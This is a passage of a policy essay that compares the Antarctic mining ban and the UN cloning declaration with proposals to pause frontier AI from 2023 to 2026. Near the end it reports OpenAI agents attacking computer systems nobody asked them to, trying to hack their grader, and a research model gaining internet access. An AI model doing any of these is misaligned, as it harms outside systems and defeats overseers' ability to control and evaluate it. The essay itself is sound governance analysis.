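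The whaling moratorium left open what would follow an inconclusive review. The drafters in Madrid settled the question in advance.

The mistaken belief that the mining ban expires in 2048 could do harm if governments planned around it. A state that expected the ban to lapse would have a reason to map the seabed now and establish itself near promising areas. The treaty states first tried to correct the belief in 2016, the Protocol's 25th anniversary year, with a resolution reaffirming the ban. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Antarctic Treaty Members Reaffirm Commitment to Mining Ban* (2016) calls the supposed expiry "a common misinterpretation". The treaty states tried again at Helsinki in 2023, with Resolution 3 in the Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting's *Final Report* (2023).

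The Helsinki resolution began as an American paper that 23 other voting states co-sponsored. These meetings decide by consensus, so none of the remaining voting states objected, but Daily Maverick, a South African newspaper, is right that this doesn't mean they supported it. The resolution is also non-binding.

### Who would notice a mine

Under the 1959 treaty, any Consultative Party may send observers to inspect any station in Antarctica at any time and without warning. The Protocol allows parties to use these inspections to check compliance with its own rules. Inspectors may see all parts of a station and the records that the Protocol requires it to keep. Their reports go to the inspected state for comment, then to all parties, and then to the public.

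Governments rarely use their right to inspect stations in Antarctica. The United States has carried out the most unannounced inspections, but the Modern War Institute at West Point counts only sixteen American ones since 1961, about one every four years. The American inspection in February 2020 was the country's first since 2012, according to HSToday's *U.S. Government Team Conducts Inspections in Antarctica*. In January 2026 an American team spent five days visiting Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations. Their main concern was possible military use of Chinese stations, not mining.

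Even without inspectors, a secret mine would be easier to detect than most banned activities. CSIS's *What Can the United States Do* puts the number of stations at about 80, mostly on the coast, where ships can resupply them. A drilling rig would need fuel, heavy equipment and a crew for months, with almost no other traffic to disguise the deliveries. Satellites could easily spot an offshore rig. Producing oil would also take years of visible preparation, so the other parties would have plenty of time to object.

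The ban's weak point is the search for oil that has to come before drilling, because the ban permits research that can show where the oil might be.

### The Russian surveys

A seismic survey ship tows airguns that release bursts of compressed air, and its instruments record the echoes from layers of rock below the seabed. Geologists use the echoes to work out how continents broke apart, and oil companies use much the same surveys to find places where oil may have collected.

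The argument centres on a Russian vessel, the *Akademik Alexander Karpinsky*, which belongs to the state geological company Rosgeologia (Rosgeo). Its surveys since the ban took effect in 1998 cover about 4.5 million square kilometres of the Southern Ocean, an area larger than the European Union, according to *Westminster moves to counter Russian ‘mining’ in Antarctica after Daily Maverick probe* (Walters, 2025). In February 2020 Rosgeo publicly announced that it had surveyed 4,400 kilometres of the Riiser-Larsen Sea, off the sector that Norway claims, to assess its oil and gas potential. S&P Global noted that several countries had mapped Antarctic geology for decades, but none had openly linked the work to a search for oil.

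Other Russian documents are equally explicit. The Rosgeo subsidiary that runs the surveys wrote in 2017 that its work helped guarantee Russia's "full participation in any form of possible future development" of Antarctic minerals. Its report for 2022 quoted a government decree that listed an information base for forecasting the continent's mineral potential among the aims of Russian research.

When British MPs raised the matter in May 2024, Rosgeo replied that all its Antarctic work "has an exclusively scientific character" and complied with Article 7. Coleman (2024) reported that the British Foreign Office agreed there was "no current evidence of a breach" and pointed to Russia's repeated assurances. Jane Rumble, the Foreign Office's head of polar affairs, told the MPs the same. Walters found only one such assurance, from 2002, in the treaty's database for roughly the previous two decades.

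The MPs' inquiry concluded in 2025 that the Protocol prohibits prospecting, and that the nature and intent of the Russian surveys "cast doubt on compliance". Alan Hemmings, a specialist in Antarctic governance, told Walters that Russia was engaged in "what is manifestly mineral prospecting". The failed convention of 1988 supports this description, because it defined prospecting as looking for areas of mineral potential "for possible exploration and development".

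Hemmings is probably right about the purpose of the surveys, but the legal conclusion is less certain. The 1988 definition never came into force, and the Protocol does not repeat it. The data can also serve real science. In 2025 a team led by Germany's Alfred Wegener Institute used the *Karpinsky*'s 1994 measurements and other data to argue that the southernmost part of an undersea plateau is volcanic and not a lost continent.

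Openness is a better test than motive for telling scientific research from prospecting. The 1959 treaty obliges states to make their scientific results freely available, while a prospector has good reason to keep them private. Russia's case that its work is scientific has grown weaker on this test, because the Rosgeo subsidiary abruptly stopped posting regular expedition reports after protests against the ship in Cape Town, where it stops on the way south. The MPs asked the British government to press for full disclosure of the data.

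The Protocol has a stronger procedure for disputes of this kind than the whaling convention does. A government that thinks another has broken Article 7 can demand consultations. If the two can't agree within twelve months on how to settle the matter, either can take it to binding arbitration, or to the International Court of Justice if both have chosen the Court. An arbitrator could apply the Court's test from the case against Japan's research whaling and ask whether the design of the surveys is reasonable for their stated scientific aims.

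No government has publicly started this procedure against Russia. The United States sanctioned the ship in February 2024, but it did so through energy sanctions outside the treaty system. The treaty's secretariat told S&P Global in 2020 that Russia had not informed it of the oil survey and had no duty to. Daily Maverick (2024) called the other governments' silence "conspicuous". It resembles the way Washington overlooked Soviet leaks from underground nuclear tests. The other governments need Russia's consent for every decision at the annual meeting, and some run seismic surveys of their own.

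This dispute is relevant to AI because most people who want a pause would exempt safety research. One experiment can show both how to control a model and how to make it stronger, and observers who can see the computers running may be no better able to judge its purpose than those watching the *Karpinsky*.

### Has anyone wanted to mine?

Rosgeo estimates that the basins it has surveyed may hold about 70 billion tonnes of oil and gas, equivalent to some 511 billion barrels. British media reported the figure widely in 2024, but it is unclear how much of the oil and gas anyone could extract at a profit.

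The independent estimate that reporters cite most often is much lower and dates from 1992, when John Kingston of the US Geological Survey calculated that Antarctica might hold 19 billion barrels of recoverable oil and 106 trillion cubic feet of gas under normal conditions. Counting only fields big enough to be worth developing there (at least 500 million barrels each), Kingston cut the figures to 6 billion barrels and 32 trillion cubic feet. The world uses roughly 100 million barrels of oil a day, so 6 billion barrels would last about two months. The few shallow boreholes in the region have not shown strong signs of a major field.

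Costs are the other obstacle. Rumble said in 2020 that mining in Antarctica would be "extremely costly" and that she saw no prospect of states agreeing to it soon. By then, Western oil companies had largely pulled back even from the Arctic, which has fewer legal barriers. A rough draft of Russia's 2002 assurance, which Daily Maverick obtained, placed the use of Antarctic minerals in the "indefinitely remote future".

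Nobody has yet seriously tested the ban. There is no record of a party wanting to open a mine and holding back because of the Protocol. High costs and the unsettled ownership of the continent would probably have kept companies away even without it. Russia's surveys offer only modest evidence that the ban itself influences governments. Russia takes care to describe them as science, which suggests that its government does not want others to see it as a violator.

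The treaty states did well to act early. In 1991 no government knew which country would gain most from mining, so it was fairly easy to promise to give up those unknown gains. AI developers and their governments already have a good idea of what they would give up by pausing.

A large discovery would put the ban under pressure, and people who study it disagree about how to prepare. Hemmings and Patrick Flamm have proposed removing the review and withdrawal provisions now, well before 2048, so that nobody could ever lift the ban. Herzog and Parson think a stricter prohibition might not survive the pressure that would follow a valuable find. Their point seems stronger, since a government under that pressure would be more likely to openly break an absolute ban than one with a slow legal way out. The Protocol also binds only its parties, 42 states as of 2023, though these include the United States,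 China and Russia.

An unchangeable ban is unlikely in any case, because it would need unanimity. The unanimity requirement protects the mining ban from repeal, but it also makes the rules around the ban almost impossible to strengthen. At the treaty meeting in Hiroshima in May 2026, China and Russia blocked special protection for emperor penguins that an overwhelming majority supported, according to Jiji Press' *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord* (2026). A 2005 annex that would make polluters liable for environmental emergencies is still not in force.

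The parties have made more progress on openness. The *Host Country Communiqué* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) records that the Hiroshima meeting welcomed the report on the American inspections in January and urged governments to make better use of the shared database where they declare their activities. *Antarctica's 'Ice Curtain' actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released* (Walters, 2026) reports that the parties released the minutes of the meeting unusually early, in June, after pressure from Australia, the Netherlands and South Korea.

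## The UN declaration on human cloning

The last of the four restraints has the least legal force. In 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration against human cloning, after its members had failed for more than three years to start work on a treaty. Even so, nobody has shown that a cloned child exists. Some people who want to halt frontier AI cite cloning as a technology that humanity chose not to pursue.

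### One technique, two uses

To clone a mammal by nuclear transfer, a scientist removes the nucleus, which holds nearly all the genes, from an egg cell. The scientist then inserts the nucleus of a body cell from the animal to be copied and stimulates the egg to divide as if it were fertilised. In 1996 a Scottish team used this method to produce Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Dolly was the only lamb born from the team's 277 reconstructed eggs.

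In reproductive cloning, a doctor would place a cloned human embryo in a woman's womb, and she might give birth to a child with the same nuclear genes as the donor. In research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, researchers would instead take stem cells from the embryo after about five days, which destroys it, and try to grow tissue that the donor's immune system would accept.

Reproductive cloning and research cloning begin with the same kind of embryo. As Langlois (2017) explains in *The global governance of human cloning*, people who believe that human life begins at fertilisation regard research cloning as reproductive too. At the UN, nobody defended cloning to produce a child, but the treaty failed because of disagreement over research cloning.

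### The reaction to Dolly

The Scottish team announced Dolly in February 1997. Within ten days President Clinton had barred federal money for cloning humans and asked privately funded scientists to hold off too. The biotechnology industry's trade association agreed at once, and urged Clinton to oppose hasty laws that might also stop useful work on cells. A national bioethics commission had ninety days to advise. Its members struggled to agree on the ethics, so they relied mainly on the danger to the child and recommended a law imposing a moratorium of three to five years. Several scientific societies adopted voluntary five-year moratoria on cloning a person by nuclear transfer.

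In 1998 one scientist announced a plan to clone humans before Congress could forbid it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) responded that it had authority over human cloning and that any attempt without its approval would be illegal. A Senate bill would have gone much further by making it a crime to create any human embryo by nuclear transfer. Drug companies, medical organisations and researchers argued that the FDA's authority and the voluntary moratoria were enough protection, and senators blocked the bill. The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States* reports that none of the bills that followed Dolly became law.

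The scientific societies gave up very little, since cloning a person was still some distance away. Their moratoria helped to fend off a law that would have heavily burdened researchers, and Herzog and Parson credit them with calming the public and forestalling stricter regulation. These effects don't show that the moratoria stopped anyone from cloning a child.

The Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998) is binding. Article 1 prohibits any attempt to create a person who shares the nuclear genes of another, living or dead. Because it defines the offence by its result, the ban also covers splitting an embryo to make twins, and it avoids the gap that newer techniques opened in many national cloning laws.

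The protocol came into force in March 2001. It binds only the states that have ratified it, and they may leave on three months' notice. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* lists 24 ratifications and nine more states, including France and Italy, that have signed without ratifying. It does not list Germany or the United Kingdom. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol* (1998) leaves the definition of "human being" to each country's law and takes no position on cloning cells for medical research. States that disagreed about embryos could therefore accept the same text, although the convention that the protocol supplements separately forbids creating embryos for research.

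### How the treaty failed

On 7 August 2001 several researchers told a meeting at the US National Academy of Sciences that they planned to clone humans. RFE/RL reported that the French health minister called on Italy to bar one of the main advocates, the fertility doctor Severino Antinori, from practising medicine. The same week, France and Germany asked the UN to begin work on a treaty against reproductive cloning.

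Their plan left research cloning for later. Both countries prohibited it at home, but according to *The United Nations Human Cloning Treaty Debate, 2000-2005*, by the American campaign group the Center for Genetics and Society, they recognised that a ban on both research and reproductive cloning could never win broad enough support. They hoped that opponents of research cloning would see the advantage of first banning reproductive cloning, which everyone condemned.

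The United States, Spain and the Vatican wanted one treaty against all human cloning. Some states feared that banning only reproductive cloning would implicitly endorse cloning for research. By the autumn of 2002, about 40 countries supported a total ban. Early in 2003, the German parliament told its government to change position because many members disliked a proposal that seemed to tolerate research their country forbade.

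UN members considered two drafts that autumn. Costa Rica's, with 45 sponsors including the United States, would have opened negotiations on a ban covering both reproductive and research cloning. Belgium's, with 14 sponsors including the United Kingdom, China and Japan, would have banned reproductive cloning and let each state choose whether to ban, suspend or regulate other human cloning.

The UN's legal committee never voted on either draft. On 6 November 2003 Iran, speaking for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to put the subject off for two years. The United Nations' *Action on Pending Drafts Not Taken* summarises the debate. Belgium's delegate supported the motion, saying that a vote on the drafts would be divisive. Uganda belonged to the Islamic group, but its delegate said that the matter could not wait. The motion passed by one vote.

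The General Assembly cut the delay to one year, but the treaty had no prospect of success. Supporters of the full ban probably had enough votes to open negotiations, but several of the countries most interested in research cloning would not have joined the treaty. In November 2004 Italy proposed a non-binding declaration instead, and governments spent three days in February 2005 arguing over its wording.

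| Date | Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 November 2003 | Committee: defer the subject for two years | 80 | 79 | 15 |
| 18 February 2005 | Committee: replace the main paragraph on cloning, as Belgium proposed | 52 | 55 | 42 |
| 18 February 2005 | Committee: recommend the declaration | 71 | 35 | 43 |
| 8 March 2005 | General Assembly: adopt the declaration | 84 | 34 | 37 |

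The first and last rows come from the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*, and the other two come from its *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005).

The nuclear powers reached a treaty in 1963 by leaving out underground testing, which suited Washington and Moscow because both wanted to continue it. France and Germany tried a similar approach at the UN by proposing a ban on reproductive cloning that left out research cloning. It failed because the United States and Costa Rica thought research cloning was wrong and saw leaving it out as permitting it. India's delegate observed in 2003 that every state agreed reproductive cloning should be banned, yet the UN adopted no binding ban. Supporters of an AI pause could lose a narrow agreement in the same way if those who want to stop all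 advanced AI refuse to sign anything less.

### What the declaration prohibits

The main paragraph of the UN General Assembly's *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* (2005) calls on member states to outlaw all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the ...". The declaration does not itself prohibit anything.

The phrase "inasmuch as" is ambiguous. If it means "because", the Assembly condemned every kind of human cloning, including research on embryos that nobody will implant. If it means "to the extent that", each government may decide which kinds offend human dignity and permit the others. The phrase "human life" is equally ambiguous. South Korea's delegate pointed out that it meant different things in different countries and religions.

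Governments voted according to how they feared or hoped the declaration would be interpreted. The British delegate opposed it because others could read it as a total ban, and added that therapeutic cloning would remain legal in the United Kingdom. China and Japan objected on the same grounds. Russia voted in favour but hoped that states would leave room for therapeutic cloning. Norway and Canada prohibited both reproductive and therapeutic cloning at home but still voted against, Norway because it saw no merit in a non-binding declaration that members had to vote on.

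The UN declaration's plainest condemnation of cloning a child appears only in its preamble, which cites a 1997 declaration by UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, under which states should not permit reproductive cloning. Belgium's delegation persuaded the committee to add this reference. Under other provisions, states should prevent the exploitation of women, whose eggs cloning requires, and consider AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria when they fund research. The UN declaration does not define cloning, require reporting or set a date for a review.

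Eighty-four of the UN's 191 members, fewer than half, voted in favour. Germany's delegate, who had supported the text in committee, said it was not a day to celebrate.

UNESCO tried again in 2008. According to Langlois, who attended some of the meetings, its working group recommended a treaty against reproductive cloning that year, only more dialogue in 2009, and a binding instrument again in 2010. Government delegates, including those from the United States, Germany and Brazil, did not want to reopen the dispute, and UNESCO dropped the idea in 2011. By 2015 the delegates were more open to a ban, but no treaty followed.

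By then research cloning had lost much of its practical importance, because in 2006 and 2007 scientists in Japan had learned to turn ordinary body cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells without using eggs or embryos. The disagreement continued because it had always been about the moral status of the embryo.

### Why no cloned child is known

Several people have claimed to have cloned a human or to be close to doing so. In the spring of 2002 Antinori said that a woman was already pregnant with a clone. That December Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement that believes extraterrestrials created humanity, announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve. It never allowed a DNA test to check the claim. In January 2004 the fertility specialist Panayiotis Zavos claimed to have placed a cloned embryo in a woman, but no pregnancy followed.

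The most damaging false claim came from a respected laboratory. In 2004 and 2005 the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk reported in the journal *Science* that his team had obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos. Investigators at his university found that he had fabricated the data, and the journal retracted both papers in January 2006. An American team succeeded in obtaining such cells in 2013.

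These cases show how hard it would be to detect a clone. The early work needs only an ordinary fertility laboratory, and a woman carrying a cloned embryo looks like any other pregnant woman. The child would look like any other child, perhaps with a strong family resemblance. A DNA comparison with the donor would settle the question in days, but only if somebody suspected cloning and knew whom to test. So failing to find a clone is weaker evidence that none exists than failing to detect a nuclear test is that none took place. Still, *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning* (Lin, 2026) found no scientific evidence of a success, and there are several reasons to think one unlikely.

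Danger is the strongest deterrent to human cloning. In January 2018 scientists in Shanghai announced two healthy cloned macaques, the first primates cloned by the method that produced Dolly. They used cells from a fetus, and needed 21 surrogate mothers and six pregnancies to get two infants. With cells from adult monkeys, 42 surrogates had 22 pregnancies and gave birth to two infants, both of which soon died. At that rate, an attempt to clone an adult human would put many women through miscarriages and might produce no surviving child. Langlois reports that advocates and opponents of human cloning mostly agree that an attempt now would be unethical on safety grounds alone. The losses also make secrecy harder, because every failed pregnancy adds people who might reveal the attempt.

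Demand is low as well. Most infertile couples can use IVF or donated eggs and sperm, and few people want a genetic copy of themselves or a relative enough to face those odds. The trade in cloned animals suggests that a market develops when there are customers who will tolerate the failures. Companies sell cloned dogs for around $50,000, and polo teams play on cloned horses.

National laws explain less of the restraint on human cloning. *Human Cloning Policies*, from the Center for Genetics and Society, counts about 46 countries with a formal ban, under a quarter of the world's total. *Variations and voids* (Pattinson and Caulfield, 2004) surveyed thirty countries and found that no two had identical rules. The United States, which has more fertility clinics than most countries, has no federal statute on human cloning. The bans do cover many of the countries with the best laboratories, including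 the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea, so they probably deter skilled teams. Professional norms also deter them. The people who announced plans in the early 2000s to clone a child did not come from the laboratories that were good at cloning animals.

Of the international measures considered here, the UN declaration on human cloning has the least evidence of any effect. There were no known human clones before it was adopted in 2005, so their absence since then is weak evidence that it worked. The states that opposed it also said they would not change their policies.

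The evidence therefore suggests that danger and low demand have done the most to hold back human cloning, with laws and norms in support. But the norms are part of the reason cloning is still dangerous, because no reputable scientist may practise it on women. Without that taboo, it might be safer by now. In 2024 Chinese scientists reported a cloned rhesus monkey that had lived for more than two years, so the medical barrier may be slowly weakening.

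### The gene-edited children

A case in 2018 showed what happens without the technical barrier. A Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to alter human embryos and implanted them. Heritable editing, which changes the genes that a child will pass on, faced much the same opposition as cloning. The European convention on biomedicine already forbade it for its members. The 2005 declaration also covered it, loosely, by asking states to prohibit genetic engineering "that may be contrary to human dignity". Chinese guidelines prohibited it too, though without criminal penalties.

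Editing an embryo's genes is much easier than cloning. The scientist injects the editing molecules into an embryo made by ordinary IVF, and the pregnancy then has about the usual chance of success. He Jiankui recruited couples in which the father had HIV and tried to disable CCR5, a gene that the virus uses to enter cells. Twin girls were born in the autumn of 2018, and a third child in 2019. The edits did not match the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV, so nobody knows how much protection they gave.

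The births became public because He Jiankui wanted credit for them. He had hired a publicist, given reporters access and posted the trial in a public Chinese registry, where a journalist found it in late November, days before an international summit on gene editing in Hong Kong. He Jiankui then announced the twins in online videos. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and at least one had learned of the pregnancy months earlier, but none made it public. If he had kept quiet, the public might still not know, because the girls show no outward sign of the editing.

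In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine without a licence. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. China then amended its criminal law, and since March 2021 implanting a gene-edited or cloned human embryo can bring up to seven years in prison. Nobody is known to have repeated the experiment, but the punishment came after three children had been born.

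In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries called for a worldwide moratorium on heritable editing, perhaps for five years. After that, any country that wanted to allow it would have to give public notice and consult others. Governments did not adopt the moratorium. A survey of 106 countries, republished in Genetic Literacy Project's *100+ countries have outlined legal restrictions on editing human embryos* (2021), found that 96 had some relevant policy. Most had no specific rule on modifying embryos in the laboratory, but 23 prohibited this research and 11 permitted it.

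Commercial interest has since grown. In 2025 at least two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, said they were working towards editing embryos to prevent disease. Preventive raised about $30 million, some of it from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Congress has barred the FDA since 2015 from considering applications for trials of embryo editing, so a company that wanted to go ahead would have to run them abroad. In May 2025 three organisations of gene-therapy researchers and companies asked for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing.

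Laws and professional norms opposed both embryo editing and cloning, and outsiders could hardly detect either. Editing was easier and promised parents something they might want, and it produced children within about six years of the invention of CRISPR.

### Cloning as a precedent for AI

Despite this record, AI writers often cite cloning to show that humanity can choose not to develop a technology. A footnote in the March 2023 open letter, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, lists cloning and inherited gene editing as technologies that society had stopped. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2024) argues for hard limits on the computation used to train AI. It criticizes people for treating the advance of AI as a given, and lists technologies that humanity chose not to develop or to advance further, including cloning, inherited gene editing,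 eugenics and advanced bioweapons.

The list is partly out of date. Three children with edited genes had been alive for years when Aguirre wrote it, and investors are now paying for more work on the technique. The Soviet Union also ran a huge secret bioweapons programme for two decades after it signed the treaty banning such weapons. Cloning is the strongest example. It shows that governments as different as those of the United States and China can condemn the same use of a technology, and that scientists can treat an experiment as off limits for almost thirty years.

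The usual objection to using human cloning as a model for an AI pause is that people gave up very little by forgoing it. No government expected cloned children to make it richer or stronger, no company expected a large market, and the likely victims of a failed attempt were the women and infants taking part. Researchers who wanted stem cells found another way to get them. An AI developer that breaks a pause, by contrast, could expect a more capable product, perhaps a military advantage for its country, and harms that fall mostly on others. The case is also subject to selection bias, because people remember the successes that lasted.

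The objection seems right to me as far as cloning goes, though it is not an argument that costly restraint is impossible.

 

Other writers rely on examples in which people gave up more. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an If Anyone Builds It page that accompanies a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, leaves out cloning. It points to uranium enrichment, which private companies may not carry out without government oversight however useful the cheap energy would be, and to American rules on drugs, housing and nuclear power that it describes as excessive. These examples are closer to AI than cloning is, because people wanted what the rules denied them. But most are national rules that a government imposed on its own firms, and no rival state stood to gain a decisive lead by ignoring them.

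## Pauses of frontier AI proposed and tried, 2023 to 2026

The first prominent call to pause frontier AI was an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies. The letter, which listed cloning among the technologies society had stopped, called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It also called for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI the same year, but no leading laboratory paused.

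The letter set a clear scope by naming a model as the limit, but it was vague about how the pause would end. The signatories wanted the laboratories to spend the six months agreeing on shared safety rules, and did not say what would follow if they failed.

In October 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The prohibition was to last until development had strong public support and there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". These clear conditions for ending the prohibition make it a moratorium, but its scope was vague. Nobody knows which training run would first produce a superintelligence, so the statement gave no developer a reason to stop any particular run.

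### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft agreement partly to fill that gap. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has long warned that superhuman AI could kill everyone. They note that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10 percent, and they think a risk that large justifies a halt.

Their plan starts with the United States and China, where most frontier development takes place. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only those two countries paused, a developer elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years. They expect nearly all other states to join once both powers have, either to gain security and access to AI computing or because of sanctions.

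The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, which could later admit others. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes a council of fifteen. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold seats, and the treaty's members would elect the other ten. A simple majority could approve a surprise inspection, so the United States or China might be outvoted on an inspection of its own data centres. Both governments would probably find the two-member council easier to accept, but it has no obvious way to settle a dispute between them.

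Under the companion text, a developer planning a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would report it in advance to a new International Superintelligence Agency and hand over all the training code. The run could go ahead if the agency did not reply within 30 days, but the agency could extend that deadline as often as it liked. It could also order a pause during a run if the model showed worrying abilities. A two-thirds vote of the council could exempt projects such as safety tests, medical technology and self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

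A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, which is further training of a model after its main run. Any new training of a model that existed before the treaty counts as post-training, so companies could keep selling their existing models but could improve them only within that smaller limit.

The main limit is already below the amount of computation used to train some models that anyone can download. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. They set the limit low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

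The draft would also require any cluster of chips with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored building. States would have 120 days to move the chips there. Sixteen H100s running flat out perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore evade the approval rule fairly easily, but could hardly break the ban without linking it to many others.

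Better algorithms would quickly weaken a compute limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the FLOP needed for a given level of ability threefold each year. At that rate, after six years a permitted run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match a run 729 times as large that used the methods of the first year, which is more than the estimated training compute of Grok 4. A single invention can also speed this up. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

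Scher and colleagues call the research restrictions they propose controversial and normally a bad idea. They would limit the restrictions to work that makes general models more capable or makes compliance harder to check. They think only thousands, or tens of thousands, of people have the skills for such work.

States outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. If any state worked towards superintelligence anyway, the coalition would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then turn to other means of disrupting the project. None of the four earlier restraints contains anything like this. A state could leave the IWC and keep whaling, and France and China tested nuclear weapons in the open air for years, facing protests and, in France's case, a lawsuit. A pause that depends on stopping outsiders is much more ambitious, and could cause a conflict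 if a nuclear-armed state refused to join.

The restrictions would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments are not ready to agree to this, so they propose adopting the agreement in stages, starting with measures that build confidence and make each country's AI work more transparent. They point out that states have usually built up arms control this way.

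The companion text, by contrast, does not recommend small first steps, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand. Both positions make sense given the group's beliefs. Governments won't start with the full treaty, but each year of preparation adds more chips to find and better algorithms to restrict.

### Pausing later

In its Plan A, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, proposes that states reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040.

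Scher and colleagues argue against waiting because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, they argue, governments have to control its use as well as its training, which would take much more intrusive inspection. They also think five years might be too short, although it could still reduce the risk substantially.

One argument for a later pause is that researchers would have more capable models to study and to help them with safety work. Whether Plan A's dates make sense depends on how fast AI improves in the meantime. Developers were already worried about that speed in 2026, three years before the planned agreement.

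### Slowing down without stopping

In July 2026 AI workers petitioned for frontier AI development to be paced. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took up the idea in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators confirm this.

Amodei gave two reasons for the change of mind. First, AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and had tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

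Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic promised to do this at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments helping where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent possible.

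Amodei thinks the 2023 letter made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. The value of a pause depends on what people would do with the extra time. By 2026 researchers had plenty to study, and Amodei thought even one or two more years could greatly reduce the risk.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk responded favourably to the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes the dangers worse but objected to letting the industry police itself, particularly on the advice of the company winning the race. The blogger Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, called the proposal a "moat" that would protect Anthropic's position.

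These critics have a point about incentives, since a rule that slows everyone helps whoever is ahead. The rule may still be right, but this is a good reason for someone other than the leading company to write it.

### What actually stopped in 2026

A company can stop its own training at once, but its rivals may carry on. A government can bind every company under its jurisdiction, but not foreign ones. An agreement between states could cover all the leading developers. By early December 2026, companies had stopped in several cases and a government had issued one narrow order, but states had not agreed to stop anything.

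| Decision | What stopped | Who decided | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Use of Anthropic's two most advanced models | US Commerce Department | Anthropic restored them on 1 July |
| August | Some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning | OpenAI | After two weeks |
| 20 September | Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | OpenAI | OpenAI resumed on 1 October |
| Announced 30 November | The main training run for Anthropic's next model | Anthropic | In January at the earliest |
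| Announced 30 November | General release of new frontier models by Anthropic | Anthropic | When its filters against misuse improve |

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) recounts how the department used export controls in the June order to make Anthropic withdraw the models. The order did not stop Anthropic from training new ones.

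OpenAI's August halt, reported by Axios, covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The September halt was broader. OpenAI (2026) explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* that a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Training resumed without a live internet connection. The company's strongest models now continually test the barriers, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

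This was a risk-management moratorium like the one on recombinant DNA in 1974, except that all the geneticists complied, while OpenAI's competitors could keep training. The September halt also lasted only eleven days, and OpenAI itself judged when it was safe to resume.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next main training run by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Smaller-scale research continued. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable.

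In December the AI Futures Project published *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), whose median forecast was that the delay would make dangerous capabilities arrive two or three days later. The figure comes from a model of AI progress, so it is very uncertain, but a small effect makes sense because Anthropic's researchers kept working and its rivals kept training models.

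The delay may matter more as an example to other companies. Amodei believes that when one company adopts a responsible practice, others copy it to attract staff and customers. This effect has limits, because if a company copies a six-week delay, any competitor that doesn't gains six weeks on it.

### The White House accord

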